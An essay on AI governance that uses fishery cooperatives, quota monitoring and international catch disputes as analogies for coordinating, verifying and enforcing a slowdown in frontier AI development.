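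The whiting results are better evidence of the contract's own effect, because Congress combined the pollock cooperatives with a buyout that retired some of the ships, which would have slowed the fishery anyway. Better machinery over twenty years probably also accounts for part of the later rise in yield. Still, members told Congress's auditors almost unanimously that the cooperatives worked better than they had expected. Members also said that fishing was safer because nobody felt compelled to race in the worst weather (GAO, *American Fisheries Act*, 2000).

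The crab cooperatives have a smaller job than the whiting cooperative had, because crab owners already had individual quotas when they began pooling them, and there was no race left to end. The cooperatives let owners put several quotas on one boat and leave other boats tied up. Lincoln and Woodley report that members also expected to deal with most ice emergencies by moving quota among themselves, with the help of a shared reserve. If a crab cooperative broke up, its members would still have their quotas, whereas the whiting cooperative's members would have gone back to racing.

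### Why these companies could agree

All three whiting sectors had a limited number of licences and a fixed percentage of the catch, so those conditions can't explain why only the factory trawlers reached an agreement. Sylvia and colleagues attribute the trawlers' agreement to the small number of companies, which ran similar businesses and had worked together before. In 2006 the shore sector had 37 boats and 12 processors, and the mothership sector had about eight processing ships and 24 boats. Boats and processors wanted different things, and only the boats held fishing rights. The mothership boats eventually formed a cooperative under later federal rules. The Whiting Mothership Cooperative's *Final Report on the 2020 Pacific Whiting Fishery* (2021) describes members bound by a common agreement to avoid salmon and rockfish.

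There seem to be few enough AI developers for an agreement to be possible. Four or five American companies lead the industry, about as many as signed the whiting agreement, and the pollock cooperative shows that a dominant company and a very small one can sign the same contract. But each whiting company could multiply its percentage by a published tonnage to calculate its share, and could see that it would earn more from slower fishing. An AI developer that believes it is about to win can't make a similar calculation of what it would get in return for giving up the prize.

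The largest gap in the comparison is that AI developers have no fixed allocation. *Fishery cooperatives and the Pacific Whiting Conservation Cooperative* (Sylvia, Cusack and Swanson, 2014) describes the allocation of rights to a defined group as a catalyst for voluntary agreements of this kind. The whiting companies only had to agree on how to divide the 34%. AI developers would also have to agree on the total, whether measured in compute, training runs or months of delay, and each would prefer a total that suited its own position.

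There is also no closed list of AI developers, and a new one would not need a permit to enter. Late in 2006 the owner of a single ship, the Starbound, bought enough permits to enter the whiting fishery as a factory trawler, probably for $1 million or more. Sylvia and colleagues thought its arrival would probably destroy the cooperative, and federal managers considered an emergency ban on newcomers. If one extra ship could threaten a ten-year-old agreement among four companies, an AI agreement that left out a capable rival would be at serious risk of failing.

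Catch is also much easier to see than progress in AI. Observers and scales on each pollock ship record what comes aboard, and managers can check the figures the same day. A developer could report the compute it used for a training run in much the same way, but a better algorithm does not pass over a scale. (Monitoring deserves fuller treatment than a comparison of contracts allows.)

People outside an agreement may also challenge it. In the Chignik salmon fishery in Alaska, regulators gave part of the catch to a voluntary cooperative and left the rest to fishermen who preferred to compete. The cooperative cut its members' fleet from 77 boats to 19. Deacon, Parker and Costello (2010) estimate that it raised the fishery's net earnings by at least 25%. The cooperative ended after two of the fishermen who had stayed out of it sued.

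### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, especially those that fix prices or divide markets, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by a "rule of reason" and condemn only those that restrain trade unreasonably. Kitts and Edwards note that victims of an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses. An agreement among rivals to produce less is one of the things the Act was meant to stop, and on its face the whiting contract divided a market.

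The companies therefore asked the Department of Justice for a business review, in which the Department states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. They wrote on 22 April 1997 and received a favourable answer on 20 May. According to the Department's *Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal* (1997), ending the race was unlikely to harm competition because the government had already fixed the total catch. The Department thought the agreement might even help competition, since working less hastily would let the companies produce more surimi from the same fish. Whiting also supplied only about 4% of the world's surimi, so the companies had little power over its price.

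The Department of Justice (2000) used the same reasoning to clear the pollock agreement, but reserved the right to sue if it harmed competition in practice. Kitts and Edwards add that the whiting companies had to agree to take their full allocation, because catching less than the limit would have invited an investigation.

This makes the whiting case a poor precedent for an AI slowdown. The companies agreed to catch the same amount of fish more slowly, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to produce less, or at least later, with no public limit to cite. The parallel would be closer if a government capped compute or set a waiting period and then let the developers arrange among themselves how to comply, because they would be dividing up an existing restriction.

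Good intentions would not protect a purely private slowdown from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said such arguments belonged in Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. AI developers would say they were delaying a hazard rather than a safeguard, but they too would be rivals agreeing not to compete on technology.

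Some agreements would carry much less legal risk. Developers could probably share information about dangerous faults, adopt the same safety tests or admit the same evaluators, provided each still decided when to release its models and what to charge. A review letter from the Department of Justice could give them some assurance about such a plan, but it would not stop a customer or competitor from suing, and the Department can refuse to give one. In 1993 it declined to rule out challenging a Californian fishermen's association that wanted to admit Canadian boat owners working in Canadian waters. An agreement that included foreign AI developers could meet similar resistance.

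Congress can go further by writing an antitrust exemption. A 1934 law allows fishermen to catch and sell fish together, but it excludes companies that are mainly processors, so the whiting companies could not safely rely on it. In the American Fisheries Act, Congress extended the exemption to processing by motherships that join a pollock cooperative. An AI exemption could cover agreements on testing, pauses and the pace of research, and require a public agency to approve them. It could leave out prices and customers, much as the whiting companies did in their contract. The exemption would not bind other countries. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

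### A plan for pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the best-known scheme for AI. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work. The developers then study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

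The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause. In the third, they all use one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to pause. Alaga and Schuett think the idea is promising but single out competition law as an obstacle. The second version is the most exposed to legal challenge because rivals promise one another to stop work. An independent auditor would reduce the need for them to talk, but they would still have agreed to stop together.

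The scheme's main advantage over a whiting contract is that developers don't have to divide anything among themselves. They only have to agree on what counts as a failed test and which work must stop. The scheme would also remove much of the disadvantage of reporting a danger, because the developer's competitors would pause too. But it could tempt a developer that was behind to report a doubtful result so that the leader would have to pause.

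Developers have since adopted weaker commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and one company's failure did not oblige the others to act. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were also unilateral. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could become the shared auditor of the third version, but only if the companies chose the same evaluators and agreed to stop on their advice.

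### Whether the companies are already free to slow down

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, his main American rivals responded warmly. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought parts of the plan needed more work. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement.

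They had agreed on much less than the whiting companies settled in an afternoon, and none of them named a pace, a penalty or a date. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators, but he also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and said a handful of organisations must not control it. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering". White also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its latest Mythos model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, which probably made the company's call for outside scrutiny less persuasive.

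David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Legally, this is true of any company acting alone. His reply is also a fair test of sincerity, since a company that believes its work could cause a catastrophe should be willing to give up some profit to avoid one.

Sacks's freedom lets a developer slow down alone, which is a poor answer to the problem of racing. In the contest among four developers for a prize of 100, each puts in 18.75 units of effort and makes a profit of 6.25. If one of them halves its effort, the other three do best by increasing theirs to about 20.6. Total effort then falls by only 5%, from 75 to 71, and the cautious developer's profit drops to about 3.8. If all four halve their effort, the total falls by half and each makes 15.6, but that requires an agreement or a common rule.

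The contest may overstate how much a company would lose by slowing down alone, since in Gan's model its rivals would slow down somewhat too. An agreement would still need enforcement. If three developers kept to half effort, the fourth could raise its profit from 15.6 to about 22 by breaking its promise, so it would need to expect a penalty of more than 6.4. Whiting companies had fees to deter this. A comparable penalty for AI developers might have to be billions of dollars.

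The whiting fleet offers some direct evidence on Sacks's argument. Before 1997, each of the four companies was free to fish slowly, but each sent out every ship it had a permit for and fished as fast as it could. They switched to fixed shares as soon as the Justice Department cleared their agreement, with the same ships and in the same season. Until then, no company could slow down without losing fish to the others.

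AI developers could find out how much competition law restricts them by drafting a specific agreement and asking the Department to review it. If the Department cleared it, they could no longer use competition law as an excuse for racing. If the Department refused, Congress would have a concrete proposal to exempt or reject.

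## Monitoring, enforcement and competitors outside the rules

A quota slows a fishing crew only if the crew can't land more than its share and nobody outside the system can take the fish it leaves. Alaska's halibut programme catches most excess landings by weighing fish at the dock, and keeps outsiders away through closed coastal waters and a treaty with Canada. AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access, but no authority tracks their compute, and no single government can regulate all of their strongest competitors.

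### From the dock to the account

Each quota holder has a permit and an account that shows how many pounds the holder may still land from a given stretch of coast. When a boat comes in, the halibut are weighed and the weight is entered in an electronic system that federal, state and treaty officials share. The system deducts the landing from the account and prints a receipt. Buyers also report the weight and price of the fish they bought, so officials don't depend entirely on what the crew reports.

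Crews can't predict exactly how much a line will bring up, so the rules tolerate small errors. Suppose a holder has 10,000 pounds left. If the boat lands 10,800, the holder can sell the whole catch, and the authorities take 800 pounds off next year's quota. If it lands 11,100, which is more than 10% over, the holder forfeits the whole excess of 1,100 pounds. At 14,000 pounds, a first offender forfeits the excess of 4,000 pounds and pays a fine of $1 a pound on it. At 17,000, the fine rises to $1.50 a pound. A holder who catches too little can carry forward up to 10% of what remains.

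The North Pacific Fishery Management Council found that about 80% of accounts needed an adjustment under this allowance in an average year between 1998 and 2014. Holders left more fish uncaught than they borrowed from the next year. In 2014, they carried forward 3.9% of the halibut limit and borrowed 0.9%.

Larger excesses are rare. Between 2005 and 2015, 0.7% to 1.2% of accounts had one each year, or several dozen cases. An enforcement agent recalled very few above 33%. Some were probably accidents, since a holder with 300 pounds left breaks the rule by landing 31 pounds too many.

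Violations at sea are harder to measure. Officers recorded an average of 103 a year from 2005 to 2010 and 79 a year from 2011 to 2015, but the number they find depends on how hard they look. The share of Coast Guard boardings of halibut boats that turned up a violation is a better measure. It ranged from 4% to 10% until 2014, then jumped to 17% in 2015, when maintenance problems reduced patrols. Many of these violations concern expired permits or missing equipment rather than stolen fish. The rate could also have risen without any change in the fleet's behaviour if officers with less time boarded only the most suspicious boats.

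Each area has its own catch limit, and weighing a fish doesn't show where it was caught, so enforcement officers particularly worry about false reports of the fishing area. Crab boats carry a device that transmits their position every 30 minutes, but boats that fish only for halibut don't have to.

Halibut boats carried no observers before 2013. In the next three years, boats under 40 feet, about 44% of the fleet, still carried none. The government selected between 11% and 24% of the larger boats or their trips for observation, depending on the year and the size of the boat. It put observers on every trip of the 15 vessels that process fish at sea. At first it excused some boats that lacked a spare bunk or enough room in the life raft, but it later narrowed these exemptions because they could make the sample unrepresentative.

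The industry pays for much of this. In 2015 the programme's extra management costs were $5.6 million, and the fee on quota holders reached its legal maximum of 3% of the value of the catch. A separate levy of 1.25%, which fishers and buyers split, pays for most of the observers. Holders who refuse to pay the management fee eventually lose the right to fish.

### Fish that never reach the dock

Because the account records only what a crew lands, a quota can tempt crews to throw back small fish and save their quota for larger ones, which often sell for more per pound. This is called high-grading. If p_L is the price per pound of a large fish, p_S the price of a small one, and c the cost of catching another pound, high-grading pays when:

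p_L − p_S > c

Suppose large fish sell for $5 a pound and small ones for $4, and catching a replacement costs 25 cents a pound. A crew that throws back a small fish and lands a large one instead earns 75 cents more per pound of quota. In a derby, the crew would keep both, because the fish it lands today do not reduce what it may land tomorrow.

Quotas also made it cheaper to replace a discarded fish. Sigler and Lunsford, whose 2001 study the Council cites, found that sablefish boats became 1.8 times as efficient at catching fish and that their variable costs fell from 8% to 5% of the value of their landings. Crews discarded more sablefish after 1995 than in the last derby years, and the Council thinks high-grading may be part of the reason. Better observer coverage may also explain some of the increase after 2013. But the same boats' discards of other species fell from an average of 5,477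 tonnes a year to 2,608. Boats also caught fewer immature sablefish, so quotas may well have reduced waste overall.

The rules against high-grading forbid a crew to discard a halibut of legal size (32 inches or longer) while anyone on board has suitable quota left. When the treaty commission estimates how many discarded fish die, it assumes that crews obey this rule, so its figures could not reveal widespread cheating. Its estimate of deaths among discarded undersized halibut fell from about 1.01 million pounds in 1994 to 0.48 million in 1995, but at least half of the drop came from the commission lowering its assumed death rate after release from 25% to 16%.

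An AI developer could do something similar if a rule limited how many models it could register. It could train five candidates, register the best and delete the rest. The regulator would see only one model, although the others had also used compute and might have behaved in dangerous ways the regulator should know about. The regulator should therefore deduct the compute used in every run from the developer's account, including abandoned runs, much as fishery managers count discarded sablefish against the catch limit.

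### Counting chips and training runs

The other steps also have rough counterparts in AI. The parallels below are inferences, since they appear in neither the fisheries documents nor the AI proposals.

| Halibut fishery | Nearest equivalent in AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permission for a large training run | Some laws require reports or tests; compute permits are only proposed |
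| Scale at the dock | Independent count of the operations that chips perform | Developers keep their own counts; outside verification is mostly a proposal |
| Quota account | Register of each developer's chips and compute | Only proposed |
| Observer | Evaluator inside the company | Started at Anthropic in October 2026, voluntarily |
| Forfeited fish and fines | Penalties for exceeding a limit on compute or pace | Only proposed |
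| Fee on the catch | Fee on developers' revenue | No general fee |
| Closed waters | Controls on exports of advanced chips | In force in the United States |
| Treaty commission | International inspectors | Only proposed |

Compute is easier to measure than fish in one respect. A developer can count operations during a run and stop at an exact number, so it wouldn't need a 10% allowance. It is harder to make sure that the developer has declared every run.

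Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records to prove how its declared training run had produced that snapshot, and inspectors would check the records against a sample of chips. Authorities would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

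Random sampling makes this less daunting than it sounds. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for an undeclared run and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the secret run uses 1% of the chips, inspectors need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it, whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million. If it uses 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000. Inspecting saved snapshots also has an advantage over putting observers on fishing boats, where a crew can behave well on the one trip in seven when somebody is watching. But the calculation covers only registered chips. Inspectors can't sample a data centre they don't know about, just as they can't sample the catch of a boat that lands its fish unseen at night.

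Detection also determines how large the penalties have to be. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G, and a cheat who gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine of F. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay when:

F > G·(1 − d)/d

When a catch is honestly weighed at the dock, the chance of detection, d, is close to one, so confiscating the excess fish is nearly enough to deter overfishing. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding a secret training run, the fine would have to exceed nine times the gain, or $9 billion for a developer that gained $1 billion. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but its researchers would still know what they had learned from training it.

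### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR's team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

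Anthropic can, however, remove confidential details. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. This is much better than trusting Anthropic's account alone, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

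Monitoring can work even when information is kept confidential. Fisheries officials keep some price data private by combining the figures for ports with few buyers, but they see the underlying figures and can act on them. METR sees confidential information but has no power to stop a training run. It also works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a halibut boat selected by the government must normally carry an observer. The fishery's levy would be a useful model for paying evaluators without making them depend on the companies they assess. At the combined halibut rate of 4.25%, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would pay $425 million a year. A much lower rate would probably be enough.

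Other companies have made weaker promises. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were among the signatories, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The terms are currently not binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

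The accord makes outside auditing a shared expectation, which could help later legislation, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An observer in a fishery with no catch limit could similarly record each boat's catch but would have no reason to send any boat home.

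### Why a model is harder to see than a catch

A halibut crew has to bring its fish ashore to get paid. The fish pass through a limited number of ports, and a buyer who is not part of the crew records the sale. But an AI developer can profit from a model without selling it, by using it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. In that case, there is no customer who could report it.

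Chips give only a partial clue to what a developer is doing. They use electricity whether they are serving customers, testing safety or training a stronger model, so a regulator that knows how many chips a company has still needs inside access to learn what they are doing. A developer can also copy a model to another building without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing, whereas a fishing crew that moved its catch would leave an empty hold.

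Officials who weigh the same halibut will agree to within a pound or so, but even an evaluator with good access can't measure AI progress that precisely. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is strong enough to trigger a waiting period, and the company would have a strong interest in the answer. A rule about compute would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule about capability, even though capability is closer to what regulators care about.

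### Closed waters and a treaty

Alaska's quotas would have been worth little if foreign fleets could have fished alongside the quota holders. In 1976 Congress claimed control of fishing out to 200 miles from the coast, and Canada made a similar claim the following year. Halibut swim across the border, but the two countries had managed them jointly since a 1923 treaty. In 1979 the two countries agreed to phase out halibut fishing in each other's waters. Their joint commission assesses the stock and sets catch limits by area, and each government decides how to divide its share.

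This arrangement let Canada slow down alone. When British Columbia adopted quotas four years before Alaska, its crews did not have to worry that faster Alaskan boats would take their fish, because the treaty already protected their part of the catch. A country that slows its AI developers has no such protection against faster developers abroad.

Closing the waters to foreign boats did not end the race for fish, and the worst derbies came afterwards. Similarly, shutting Chinese companies out of the market for advanced chips would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with most of their reasons to race one another.

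Some boats inside the boundary had no sablefish quota but still caught sablefish while fishing for cod and halibut. They had to throw the sablefish back, and managers counted those fish against the limit. Partly as a result, the catch by boats using hooks and pots in the central Gulf of Alaska exceeded its limit in nine of the twelve years from 2004 to 2015. An AI company outside an agreement could similarly reach a restricted capability without aiming for it, for example if a model trained to find software faults became good at exploiting them.

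### Mackerel without an agreement

States that fish for Northeast Atlantic mackerel have agreed that the stock needs a catch limit, but not on how to divide the catch. The UK, Norway and the Faroe Islands reached a deal in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024), but it did not include every country that fishes for mackerel.

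Scientists advised a total mackerel catch of just over 174,000 tonnes for 2026. *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes and described this as 22.5% of the total allowable catch. That implies a total of about 300,000 tonnes, about 70% above the advice. The shares that countries claim can also add up to more than the total. If four countries each claim 30% of a limit, each can say it is fishing within its share even though together they exceed the limit by a fifth.

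The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea recommends a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, more than double its advice for 2026, because the spawning stock has risen above its precautionary limit (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. Both descriptions could be right if the cut is measured against what boats actually caught, which would put the 2026 catch at about 395,000 tonnes, more than twice the advice for that year. The higher advice should make a deal easier, but British fishermen and processors were still asking for a wider international agreement in October (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

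Russia's quota has grown nearly fivefold since 2004, so an allocation based on catches from that time would give it a small fraction of what it now claims. China might object for the same reason to a treaty that divided compute according to past use, since it would lock in the American lead just as China was trying to catch up. American negotiators would have just as strong reasons to reject equal shares.

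The other states couldn't set Russia's quota, but they could make it harder to use. From August 2026, the regional fisheries commission capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred its other members from refuelling boats carrying more than that or transferring fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such boats, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Buyers can add pressure too, and in *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, Sturgeon (2026) reports that European supermarkets want a lasting plan for mackerel and herring. It is too soon to tell whether these measures will reduce Russia's catch.

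### China, open models and newcomers

The nearest AI equivalents of refuelling and port access are advanced chips, the machines that make them, and rented computing power. A group of countries could refuse to supply these to developers that ignored common safety rules. This would make competing outside the rules more expensive, but it would also encourage China to build its own supply, and smugglers would profit from any gaps in the controls.

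An open-weight model is harder to keep out. Its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. A government can't stop it at a port or recall every copy. Chip controls still limit how many copies someone can run and how much further training they can do. But a company under a compute cap could start from a foreign open-weight model and skip much of the training that the cap was meant to limit. A workable rule would have to count the compute used to train the downloaded model, or assess the finished model instead.

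Rules are easier to enforce on newcomers at home because they are subject to the same courts. A law could apply to any company that crosses a threshold, whether or not it had joined an earlier agreement. Even a register of several hundred such companies would be manageable, since Alaska had over 2,800 quota holders to bill in 2015, but checking how each company used its chips would be far more work.

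AI looks more like halibut than mackerel in one respect. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most frontier development. Other countries could still host data centres for companies trying to avoid the rules, so they would eventually need to join.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have started to talk but have not agreed on a limit. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke,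 *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise. An incident channel could still stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side has promised anything an inspector could measure.

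Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could be a start on shared monitoring, but the proposal sets no overall limit to divide into shares.

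American support for binding rules is doubtful. The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president made clear at the launch of the White House accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). These positions leave room for voluntary audits and incident reports, but very little for an international limit that inspectors could enforce.

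### Whether slowing alone gives away the lead

The usual argument against a national slowdown is that a rival would use the time to get ahead. Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants export controls to continue alongside talks with China.

The contest among four developers for a prize of 100 shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Suppose that three of them are American and a new law halves their effort, but the law doesn't bind the fourth, which is abroad. The foreign developer does best by raising its effort from 18.75 units to about 25, and its chance of winning rises from 25% to 47%. Total effort still falls from 75 to 53. The law therefore makes everyone safer if the danger comes from the total amount of hurried work, but it could make Americans worse off if the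 danger comes mainly from who wins.

If export controls double the foreign developer's cost per unit of effort, it can't compete profitably while the other three race at full speed. If those three halve their effort, it enters and has an 18% chance of winning. The controls therefore greatly reduce the downside of a slowdown, but a slowdown also gives a weaker rival a reason to try harder.

Supporters of pacing, such as Parrack, reply that the United States has a large enough lead in compute to give up some of it. How long the lead would last depends on how much each generation is delayed. Suppose China is six months behind and does not slow down. If a 60-day waiting period set American developers back 30 days per generation, they would lose their lead after six generations, or after just over three if it set them back 54 days.

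Another reply is that followers learn from leaders, as Arbel and Tokson's examples of copying suggest. If Chinese developers depend on American releases for part of their progress, slower releases would slow them down too. This effect is weaker if China's own research is catching up. And a developer that delays releasing stronger models while using them internally may widen its lead instead of reducing it.

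The argument that slowing down hands competitors the lead is therefore strong against a long halt by one country, but much weaker against a wait of a few weeks or a requirement to admit evaluators. A government could also limit the risk of falling behind by having the longer delays expire unless other countries adopted them. It would need a way to check whether they had, so work on verification is worth starting before there is an agreement.
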